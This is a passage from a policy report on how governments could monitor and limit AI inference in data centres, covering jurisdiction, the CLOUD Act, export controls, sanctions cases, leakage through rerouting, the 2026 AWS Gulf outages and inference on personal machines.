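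Network traffic might show whether a site is doing research or serving customers, because customers' questions must enter the building and the answers must leave it. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to have little outside traffic, which providers already meter. Rollouts could also have little outside traffic, but an agent learning to use the web would generate some.

Heim and colleagues recommend combining these signs. The customer would declare what it planned to run, the provider would compare the declaration with technical data, and staff would investigate any mismatch. They judge this likely to be feasible for large training and inference workloads. In one set of tests, classifiers distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, but the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre.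 An error rate of 5 per cent might also be too high if each error led to a report to a regulator.

| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Rental and billing records | Tenant's chips and hours | Providers already collect them |
| Customer identification | Company behind the account | Likely feasible for large tenants |
| Token and account records | Requests and tokens for each customer | In commercial use |
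| Provider's technical data | Probable type of workload | Likely feasible at large scale |
| Sensor on a chip's power cables | Training, inference or non-AI work | Tested on one H200 |
| Power meter for the building | Large training runs | Tested in simulation |

### Privacy

As Ansari points out, monitoring individual requests is far more intrusive than monitoring a training run, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble. Ansari adds that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. A government might also misuse its access. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to obtain access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services. Foreign customers could reasonably expect governments to use a system for monitoring AI to gather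 intelligence too.

Supporters of monitoring reply that enforcing a limit on the quantity of inference doesn't require anyone to read the requests. Officials could use figures that providers already record, such as chip-hours, electricity and total tokens. Heim and colleagues would check only the few customers with very large workloads, and providers would report to the government only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Hospitals could get an exemption based on the identity of the account, without anyone looking at what doctors ask.

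This answer works less well as the technical data become more detailed. Many large models contain groups of parameters called "experts", only a few of which process each token. Ansari discusses distinguishing tasks, such as writing code and recalling facts, by logging which experts each request uses, and expects this to be possible within two to three years. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from the same kind of information. These logs could therefore be nearly as sensitive as the conversations themselves, even though they contain no text.

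Confidential computing may eventually let a company prove a particular fact about its workload without revealing its users' data. Some chips, including the H100, can run a program in a protected area that the operator can't inspect, then issue a cryptographic statement about what ran there. In 2024 Heim and colleagues said that nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial use. In a 2026 review, Ansari estimated that it was two to three years away for inference, mainly because model companies had not yet built it into their services.

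A regulator's ability to investigate past use also depends on how long companies keep records. OpenAI normally keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days, and Google keeps its own for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. A regulator investigating a breach from six months earlier would find many of the detailed records deleted. Monthly totals for each customer would be enough to check a quota, and companies could keep them for years with much less harm to privacy than keeping detailed logs.

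## Which states have authority over a data centre

A regulator who knows where the chips are and who rents them still needs legal authority to order a cut in inference. Several states can claim authority over the same site. A data centre in Malaysia may belong to a Singaporean company, contain American-designed chips and serve users in Brazil. All four governments would have some basis for making rules about it, but only Malaysia's could send officials into the building.

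### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law separates the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. A state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a recognised connection to that conduct. France can make it a crime for a French citizen to commit murder in Peru, but French police can't arrest her in Lima unless Peru agrees. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it.

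A government that wants to slow a foreign data centre therefore has to put pressure on people and property at home. It can fine the parent company, prosecute executives, freeze bank accounts or refuse future business. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) say in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that whether a claim of jurisdiction leads to actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. A company that earns most of its revenue in the United States will usually obey an American order about a site in Malaysia, but one with no staff, assets or customers in the United States might ignore it.

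A host government can also have authority without much practical control. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it). A government with full legal authority over a site but no access to its management software can cut the power, but it needs the operator's help to reduce inference by 30 per cent without interrupting service to hospitals that use the same servers.

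### Four grounds for authority

Location is the strongest basis for a state's authority over a data centre. A state can regulate any data centre within its borders, whoever owns it, and can use its own police and electricity companies to enforce the rules.

The second ground is the nationality of the provider. States may regulate their own citizens and companies abroad, so the United States can make rules for Microsoft's conduct in Ireland. But a cloud provider often runs a foreign site through a legally separate local subsidiary, in which case the home state has to order the parent company to use its control over the subsidiary.

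A third possible ground for authority is the nationality of the chip maker. It is the most disputed of the four, because in international law a company's nationality doesn't ordinarily extend to the goods it sells. The United States nevertheless claims authority over American chips after they leave the country, and over many foreign products made with American technology. Foreign buyers mostly comply, partly because they want to buy the next generation of chips.

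The last ground is the effect on a state's own users. Richardson and colleagues explain that the territorial principle covers conduct that takes place in a state's territory or has substantial effects there. The EU's AI Act relies on a similar idea when it regulates companies outside Europe that offer models to Europeans. A government can use this ground even if it has no AI chips in its territory, but it can usually enforce limits only on the service its residents receive, and the machines abroad can continue to serve everyone else.

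### Territory, owners and chip makers compared

The team behind the 2023 census of cloud regions later extended it to cover the first three grounds. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide "compute sovereignty" into three levels:

1. how much AI compute a country has on its territory
2. the nationality of the companies that own the data centres
3. the nationality of the companies that supply the chips

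A later census by the same researchers used the same method but covered nine public cloud providers, which together have about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. In 24 of those countries the chips were suitable for training. The earlier census covered fewer providers, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure market growth.

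An Amazon cloud region in Frankfurt with Nvidia chips is German by location, but its owner and chip maker are American. If the French company OVHcloud owned it, only the chip maker would be American. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that a country can have compute sovereignty at one of these levels but not at another, and that the level that matters most depends on the government's aims.

States with authority over a data centre differ mainly in how quickly and precisely they can limit inference. The host state can disconnect a site within hours. The owner's home state can limit inference more selectively, but only if the owner obeys. A state with authority over the chip maker can block future shipments and may stop software updates, but the chips already installed keep running.

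Like the earlier census, this one doesn't measure how much compute each region has. Estimating how much foreign compute a home state could influence requires some measure of each site's size.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues used investment as that measure. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they used the AI search tool Perplexity to check whether each of 193 countries had "any sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand and recorded 26 variables for each project.

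The search produced 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, together worth $360 billion. It excluded the United States because US authority over domestic sites is already clear. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
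|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fairly few of the projects, but theirs were much larger than average. Measured by investment, American companies were the only operators from either the United States or China in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. Chinese operators were most common in parts of Africa and South Asia. More than $10 billion of projects, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, had no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

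The paper puts the share of investment with foreign operators at about 53 per cent, but that figure appears to count Chinese companies' sites in China as foreign. Chinese companies' sites outside China account for only 1 per cent of investment, so the foreign share is closer to 49 per cent.

The larger uncertainty is that 36 per cent of investment has no known operator. Some of these projects were only plans and may not have had an operator yet. The American share of investment with a known operator was about 75 per cent. The search question may also have favoured projects that governments promote as national achievements over ordinary commercial sites. Information about China was scarce.

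Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's compute. They start with 54 per cent on American territory, a figure from Synergy Research Group, and add 48 per cent of the remainder:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

Synergy's figure covers hyperscale data centres in general. Epoch AI's more recent estimates are a better starting point for AI compute: 72 per cent in the United States, 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent elsewhere. If American companies operate 56 per cent of the AI compute outside the two countries and none in China, then about 82 per cent of all AI compute is either in the United States or operated by American companies abroad (0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56)). If they operate 75 per cent of the compute outside the two countries, the total is about 86 per cent.

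Authority over American operators would therefore add 10 to 14 percentage points to American coverage, *c* in the earlier formula. Halving inference at domestic sites and American-operated sites abroad would reduce the world's inference by 41 to 43 per cent before leakage, compared with 36 per cent for domestic sites alone. The gain is modest because so much AI compute is already in the United States. Authority over Chinese operators would add almost nothing to China's coverage.

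Some of these operators have little control over the chips. The researchers' list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents space, power and network connections to companies with their own servers. An American order could make Equinix disconnect a tenant, but Equinix couldn't limit the tenant's servers to half as many requests. Richardson and colleagues also expect that the United States will have to negotiate its claims with host countries, as it has over access to data.

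### What the CLOUD Act covers

The best-known American law on data centres abroad is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018. It grew out of a dispute in which American investigators had a warrant for emails, but Microsoft refused to hand them over because they were stored in Dublin. In Wall, Blanco and colleagues' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court whether a provider must disclose emails within its control even if it has "decided to store that material abroad". Congress settled the matter by passing the Act before the court ruled.

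To use the act, investigators first need a warrant, subpoena or court order under existing American law. The provider must then preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. If the provider thinks disclosure would break another country's law, it can ask an American court to cancel or change the demand. According to CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, that country must have a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the act, and the provider must reasonably believe that the target is not an American and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the foreign law.

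The court then weighs the interests of the two countries under the principle of comity, which the Congressional Research Service (2018) defines as respect for foreign sovereignty.

*Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) reports that only Britain and Australia have CLOUD Act agreements with the United States and that talks with the EU and Canada have stalled. The agreements let the partner country request data directly from American companies. Britain used its agreement to support an order that Apple decrypt users' data, although the act bars such agreements from creating new duties to decrypt.

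The act concerns data, so it doesn't let officials switch off a chip or limit how many tokens it produces. It could help investigators obtain a customer's usage records from a server in Ireland, but only under the legal procedures that already apply to such records. Daskal says the act mainly clarified that the location of the data doesn't matter, though many people have mistaken it for a new surveillance power.

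Congress could use the same approach for computing capacity by requiring American companies to apply a limit to all the AI chips they control, at home or abroad. Such a law would avoid arguments about where each request ran, but it would probably cause more conflict with host countries. Switching off chips in Dublin takes a service away from Irish customers, whereas handing over a copy of an email stored there leaves the original in place.

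### Export rules that follow American technology

American export rules already apply to chips abroad. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers, cover goods in the United States, American goods anywhere in the world and some foreign goods made with American technology. The regulations can therefore cover Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them.

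The department decides which products, destinations and users need a licence. It can publish a general rule or privately tell one company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The licence requirement can continue after delivery, so an owner in Malaysia may need permission to re-export a chip to another country or transfer it to another user within Malaysia. A company that breaks the rules risks fines and the loss of future supplies, and its managers can face prison.

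None of these steps makes running a lawfully obtained chip an export. The department could refuse new licences, or grant them only if the buyer accepts limits on how it uses the chips. Limiting the use of chips already in Malaysia would be much harder, unless their licences contained a suitable condition.

In June 2026 the department tried to control running models instead. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls applied to any location outside the United States and to all foreign persons, including those inside the country. The government was worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass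 method was narrow and that other public models could find the same weaknesses.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company later also had to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the controls ended on 30 June, when a second letter stated that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models.

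A government can therefore make an American company withdraw a model worldwide in an evening without knowing where any of the chips are. But the order may have reduced total inference very little, because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models.

Its legal basis was also uncertain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the department might have been controlling: the model's weights, dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but they stay on the company's servers when someone asks Claude a question. Some outputs might count as controlled technology if they help people develop controlled products such as cyberattack tools. Controlling access is the hardest to justify, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software over the internet.

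The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds only a weak argument that access to Fable counts as a "release" of technology. The regulations treat a release to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code, and the department has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on a very large number of its answers. However, the regulations exclude finished programs from this rule, even though a programmer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

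Congress could remove the doubt by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The act would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Even then, export law would be poorly suited to limiting inference in general, because it would not cover American citizens using an American model in the United States.

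American sanctions law already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but it depends on a declared national emergency and has an exception for "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A government trying to protect office jobs would struggle to use it against ordinary customers.

### When providers cut off foreign customers

In July 2025 an EU law led an American company to cut off a customer in India. On 18 July the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in Gujarat and is 49 per cent owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, whose employees lost access to official email and company data. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining of an "abrupt and unilateral suspension" of services it had paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in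 Delhi High Court* (2025).

Microsoft restored Nayara's services by 30 July. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Nayara's lawyer told the judge the matter had been resolved, while Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about continuing the service. WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) reports that Nayara described the outcome as a decision in its favour. Because Microsoft had already restored the services, the court did not need to decide whether Microsoft had been right to apply EU sanctions in India.

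A second dispute arose when SAP India, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, stopped supporting Nayara's accounting software on 24 July. Nayara argued that EU sanctions were irrelevant because two Indian companies had made a contract under Indian law for services in India. Justice Amit Bansal's order in *Nayara Energy Limited vs SAP India Private Limited & Anr* (2025) quotes the EU rules at issue. The rules apply to companies formed under the law of a member state, wherever those companies act, and to any company for business it does at least partly in the EU. European parent companies must also make their "best efforts" to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions.

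SAP India said it could not provide the service without its parent. Its lawyer told the court that its officials would end up in a German jail if it resumed work, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*. The contract also excused SAP if export laws, including European ones, prevented it from providing support. On 23 September the judge refused to order the service restored immediately and asked for a written reply. He remarked that things were not in SAP India's control. The case was still pending in March 2026, according to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*.

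Another well-known case is less clear. After the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* repeats this report. But heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not stopped or suspended services to the court.

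The Nayara cases show that providers sometimes apply one state's law to customers in another. They are weaker evidence that a foreign government could throttle a whole data centre, because each concerned a single customer whose accounts the provider could suspend without affecting anyone else. An order to halve inference in Mumbai would affect thousands of Indian companies, so the Indian government would have a much stronger reason to resist.

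### A question from Brazil answered in Malaysia

Suppose people in Brazil use a chatbot from an American company. The company rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean operator, which owns both the building and the chips. The chips are American designs. Leaving aside whether each government has suitable legislation, the four states could act as follows:

| State | Ground | Possible order | Whom it could punish |
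|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Site | Cut the power, close the site or run fewer chips | Operator and its local staff |
| Singapore | Operator's nationality | Run fewer chips or drop the tenant | Operator and its directors |
| United States | Model company's nationality | Withdraw a model or serve fewer tokens | Model company |
| United States | Chips' origin | Stop new shipments or transfers | Chip seller, and the operator through lost supplies |
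| Brazil | Users | Stop or limit the service in Brazil | Company's Brazilian subsidiary and assets |

Suppose an American company answers Brazilian users' questions from a data centre in Malaysia. Of the three countries, Malaysia has the most direct control over the machines, since it can shut down every chip in the building. But it has the least control over the service, because the company can send the questions to a data centre in another country. If they go to Virginia, Malaysia can't order the company to serve fewer Brazilians from there.

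Singapore could achieve nearly the same cut through the operator, if the operator obeys. It would probably need a new law, since its rules on land and electricity don't cover buildings in Malaysia. If the operator had set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Singapore would have to act through the parent. The operator might also sell the site to a Malaysian company, and Singapore would then have no claim to jurisdiction.

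The United States has the widest reach because it has authority over the model company's service everywhere. It could order the company to limit its tokens in all countries, so the company could not avoid the limit by moving requests to another country. But this would not slow the Malaysian chips, because the operator could rent them to another company, perhaps to run an open-weight model. The United States could also withhold new chips, but this would not hurt the operator until it wanted to expand or replace its hardware.

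Brazil can do little about the chips, but it can make the service hard to reach. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the social network X after it failed to name a legal representative in Brazil. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a related satellite internet company, to collect X's fines. X complied with the court's demands and returned in October. A similar order against the chatbot would reduce inference for Brazilians who didn't get round the block, but it would leave that capacity free for users elsewhere.

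### When orders conflict

Most differences between these states' rules would not create a legal conflict. If the United States forbids a service that Malaysia merely allows, the company can obey both by stopping the service. The stricter rule then prevails, which helps a government that wants less inference. A conflict arises if one state forbids what another requires, for example if Malaysia orders the operator to keep serving local hospitals while Singapore orders it to switch off the same chips.

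The Congressional Research Service notes that American courts may excuse a breach of American law, or reduce the penalty, when another country's law compelled it, but the judge decides, so a company can't count on this. The CLOUD Act's own procedure would not help in this example, because it applies only to data and none of the other three countries has an agreement under the Act.

A 1982 dispute resembled the Malaysian example. The Reagan administration banned foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies that used American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. A Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver its goods, because the court did not accept that American law could treat a Dutch company as American.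 The United States penalised some of the companies that delivered, then lifted the ban in November after negotiating with its allies.

The Dutch court could order delivery partly because Sensor Nederland was able to deliver without its parent, whereas SAP India said it couldn't support Nayara without help from Germany. A foreign-owned subsidiary that runs a data centre may be in either position. Its staff can keep the electricity on, but if engineers abroad control the management software and the model's weights, a local court may be unable to keep the service running.

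If courts and diplomats can't resolve the conflict, the company has to choose which law to break. It will probably compare the penalties, the revenue at stake in each country and the danger to its staff. The United States will usually have the most leverage over a large American cloud provider. A Singaporean operator with most of its buildings in Malaysia might well put Malaysian law first.

Using this power abroad could also weaken it. The Fable order increased European worries about dependence on American AI, although Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which has four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location and aims to keep non-EU providers from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work.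 American companies have begun to sell "sovereign" services that promise more local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. If European customers moved to European operators, the United States would lose part of the 10 to 14 percentage points of coverage that its companies' foreign sites provide.

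## What happens when requests are served elsewhere

If a government slows the data centres it has authority over, the companies that use them will try to send their requests to data centres outside its authority. For written answers, this may require only a change of settings. The number of spare chips elsewhere limits them more, and largely determines leakage, the share of the removed inference that other capacity replaces.

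### How cloud services choose a region

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to Claude and other models through a service called Bedrock, which can forward a customer's request from one cloud region to another. With a global profile, Bedrock can send the request to any of Amazon's commercial regions, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. To use a global profile, a programmer chooses a model version whose name begins with "global", and an administrator grants permission. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* says global routing costs about 10 per cent less than routing within one part of the world. Global routing works for agents and large batches of documents as well as single questions.

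Google Cloud recommends its global address, described earlier, to customers who run into capacity limits in one region or want protection if a region fails. Because that address forwards requests to wherever capacity is free, it would send fewer to a throttled region even if nobody was trying to evade the throttling.

Customers can also restrict where their requests go. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* describes profiles that keep processing within an area such as the United States or the European Union, and Google offers similar choices. To stop global routing, an AWS customer has to ban requests whose region is "unspecified". Banning particular regions by name isn't enough, because Bedrock doesn't record the destination when it checks permission for a global request.

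A government could order providers to switch off global routing for customers in its territory. It would need authority over the provider or the customer, but not over any foreign data centre. Officials checking compliance could misread the records, because AWS keeps a customer's logs in the region that received the request and bases the price on that region. If they counted requests or revenue by region, they could attribute inference that took place abroad to a throttled region.

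### Which uses tolerate the delay

Serving a request from a data centre 10,000 kilometres away adds at least 100 milliseconds, the time a signal takes to travel there and back. The user waits for this round trip once per answer, not once per token, because the distant chips generate the whole answer and stream the tokens back. At 80 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes five seconds, so a 100-millisecond delay adds 2 per cent. Opening a new encrypted connection takes a few more round trips, which could bring the delay to 300 or 400 milliseconds, but software usually keeps connections open between requests.

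Distance matters little for agents. If an agent calls the model 300 times while its tools stay in the user's country, the distance adds 30 seconds to a job that might take an hour. The company could avoid most of that delay by moving the tools next to the model. An insurer that has a model read 50,000 claims overnight would not notice the delay.

Spoken conversation is more sensitive to delay. People usually begin a reply about a fifth of a second after the other person stops talking, and 100 milliseconds in the cable would take up half of that time. Delay also hampers remote control of robots and code suggestions that appear as a programmer types. But rerouted requests rarely have to travel 10,000 kilometres. A call centre in Lyon could use chips near Oslo, about 1,600 kilometres away, with a minimum delay of 16 milliseconds, which callers would not notice.

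### Spare capacity

Rerouting increases inference elsewhere only if the other data centres have spare chips. If they are full, each request that moves there displaces another. Total inference then falls by the full amount of the cut, but different people may be affected. For example, a bank in the throttled country can pay more and keep its service, while someone abroad with a free account gets a slower or smaller model.

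Capacity appears to be tight, which is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast of a shortage, described earlier. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, as saying in September 2026 that people don't realise "how scarce" inference capacity is. Copie's company benefits when customers want more cloud capacity, so he is not a neutral source. Companies also have more slack than a shortage suggests, because they can use chips that are idle outside busy hours or postpone research.

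Let *s* be the extra inference that data centres outside the limit could supply, as a fraction of what they supply now. They hold a share 1 − *c* of the compute, so they can add at most *s* × (1 − *c*) of the world's inference. The limit removes *c* × *t*. Leakage therefore can't exceed

*s* × (1 − *c*) ÷ (*c* × *t*)

or 100 per cent, whichever is lower.

Suppose data centres outside the country imposing a limit could produce a quarter more inference than they do now. The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute. If it halved inference on its territory, other countries could replace at most 19 per cent of the loss. If a country with 5 per cent of the compute made the same cut, it would remove 2.5 per cent of the world's inference, and other countries could replace that about nine times over. A small country's limit is therefore likely to be offset abroad far more than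 an American one, even if the rules are identical.

### Laws, contracts and network links

Many countries require banks, hospitals or government agencies to keep certain data within their borders. If the law also covers processing, a bank subject to it can't send customers' questions to a model abroad, so throttling domestic chips reduces the inference the bank can buy. A government worried about inference moving abroad could extend such rules to more companies. It would then have to decide what happens to a hospital that can use only throttled chips.

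Contracts can also restrict where requests are served. A customer whose contract promises processing in the EU can't be served from Virginia until both sides change the terms. Cloud providers also limit each customer's usage. AWS sets quotas of tokens per minute for global routing, and for some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, each output token counts as five toward the quota. A company that suddenly moved all its work to the global service might reach its quota and have to ask for more.

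The destination also needs a copy of the model. Copying is quick if the developer allows it. The 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model in earlier examples, would take about seven minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. But a developer may refuse to put a secret model in a country where it fears theft.

Network links rarely limit the delivery of text, though video needs far more capacity. A 1,000-token answer is about 4 kilobytes, so a link of 100 gigabits per second could carry roughly 3 million answers a second. Even if the data sent with each token made answers 30 times larger, the link could carry about 100,000 a second.

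A government can cut the links itself, but doing so is very damaging. Iran kept its population almost entirely offline for 88 days from 28 February 2026, according to Cloudflare traffic measurements reported in *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026). Blocking particular AI services, as Brazil blocked X, would be much less damaging, though some users would bypass the block.

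### The damage to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iranian drones disabled much of Amazon's cloud capacity in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. No government has throttled a whole cloud region to limit AI, so these attacks are some of the best evidence of what customers do when a region suddenly loses capacity. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over if another fails. The Emirates region had three.

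The loss of one AWS zone on 1 March put pressure on the spare capacity of the other two within hours. According to the event log published by AWS (2026), objects struck a data centre in the zone at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire, and the fire department shut off the building's power. Within about two and a half hours, most AWS services had shifted their traffic to the other two zones. Two hours later, AWS warned that demand in those zones had risen and that customers might have to wait longer for new machines or choose another type.

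About 17 hours after the first strike, a second zone lost power. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region, and AWS advised them to recover from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". The strikes disrupted more than 109 services within hours, according to Capacity's *The Gulf gamble*. The log lists Bedrock among them, so the damage affected some AI inference, but the log doesn't show how much.

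In Bahrain, a drone landed close enough to damage one facility. A second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

The ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and two payment companies were running again within about three days, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. The article reported that disrupted services were recovering as they moved to Amazon sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM's own website was one of these services, and its staff restored missing data by hand from local copies.

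The software company Kong had prepared another region in the Middle East and moved all its services there by 5 March. But Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that the address of one component still pointed to the failed region until that morning. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its digital services after 48 hours but did not say what had caused the failure, according to The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48 hour disruption* (2026), so this may not be a case of rerouting.

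A wider survey suggests that fast moves abroad were unusual. On 3 March a security company tested 30,910 internet domains with addresses in the affected parts of Amazon's network, and published the results in Whisper Security's *AWS Middle East Infrastructure Disruption* (2026):

| Result on 3 March | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Responding | 16,717 | 54% |
| Moved to a new address | 8,301 | 27% |
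| Moved to an address outside the UAE and Bahrain | 1,389 | 4% |
| Still at the old address and unreachable | 11,273 | 36% |

The rows overlap because some domains that moved were responding and others were not. Owners may have abandoned some of the unreachable domains before the strikes, and a web address doesn't always show where the computing happens. But two days after the attack, most of the domains that had moved were still in the same two countries, on new Amazon addresses.

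Migration abroad took longer. At the end of April AWS said its Emirates region could not reliably support customers' applications and that repairs would take several months. Ohlsen found that traffic to the region stayed low throughout the second quarter. In September AWS said most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions.

Many customers had trouble moving elsewhere because of their stored data. MongoDB, a database company, told customers in its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they could not move workloads out of Bahrain and that data held only there had no recovery option. In September AWS acknowledged that it could not restore that data, or data held only in the first Emirates zone to be hit.

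Government agencies, banks and healthcare providers under data-location rules also could not legally move to a working region abroad, according to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. By 10 March, the Emirates' central bank had given banks short-term permission to move some data to foreign data centres, though no other Gulf state had loosened its rules in a similar way, as Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reports. The central bank wanted services restored, whereas a government that had deliberately imposed a throttle would have a reason to leave such rules in place.

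Inference would probably move faster than these businesses did. A chatbot request usually carries the text the model needs, and a large provider already has copies of its models in several regions. A throttle also leaves stored data intact and may come with notice, so customers could copy their files first.

Amazon's Gulf regions were small, and the rest of its network could take over their work. Virginia has far more capacity, so a large cut there would be much harder to absorb. There is little evidence about AI work in particular. Sunil Gupta, chief executive of the Indian data-centre company Yotta, said in Business Today's *West Asia crisis forces rethink of AI infrastructure, puts India in focus* (2026) that training and inference were moving to India, but his company sells computing capacity there.

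### Models on personal machines and small clusters

Some inference can run outside large data centres. No cloud provider can slow an open-weight model running on a laptop. Ansari treats this as a gap in coverage, because the monitoring and enforcement methods in the review mostly depend on a commercial provider. Ansari also cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete.

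Memory largely determines which models a personal machine can run. The parameters must fit in it, and to write each token the processor has to read the parameters that token uses. For one user, the maximum speed is therefore

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the parameters read per token

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at four bits each needs 4 gigabytes of memory. On a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory, the model can generate at most 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A gaming GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory that reads 1,800 gigabytes a second could run a 30-billion-parameter model at up to 120 tokens a second. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model designed to run on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory. Models of these sizes can summarise documents, translate and draft replies to customers.

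Kimi K2.6 is too big for almost any personal computer. It fits on four desktop machines with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or on a single server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total. The server needs about 11 kilowatts, so a company could install one in an office with suitable power and cooling. One server could handle requests from many employees at once, which makes small clusters a more serious source of leakage than laptops.

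Volunteer networks divide one large model among many people's machines, so each token has to pass through several homes in turn. If a model is spread over ten homes with 30 milliseconds between each, the network delay alone is about 300 milliseconds per token, which limits output to roughly three tokens a second. A distant data centre adds its delay only once per answer. The developers of Petals, a volunteer network launched in 2022, reported about one token a second for a model with 176 billion parameters. Because these networks are slow but can handle several requests at once, they suit background work better than conversation. Users also have to trust strangers' computers with their data.

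Agents need more tokens than most home machines can produce. A job that generates a million tokens would take the laptop in the example about 11 hours, and its small model would make more mistakes than a leading one. The laptop would also have to process documents, code and the results of earlier steps, which can contain many more tokens than it generates.

Data centres are also more efficient because many users can share each read of the model's weights. In the 72-chip rack described earlier, a batch of 100 users takes about 920 milliseconds and a batch of 435 takes about 1,090, so the rack serves more than four times as many users in 18 per cent more time. A computer with one user has to read the weights for that user alone, and its chip sits idle whenever the user has nothing to ask.

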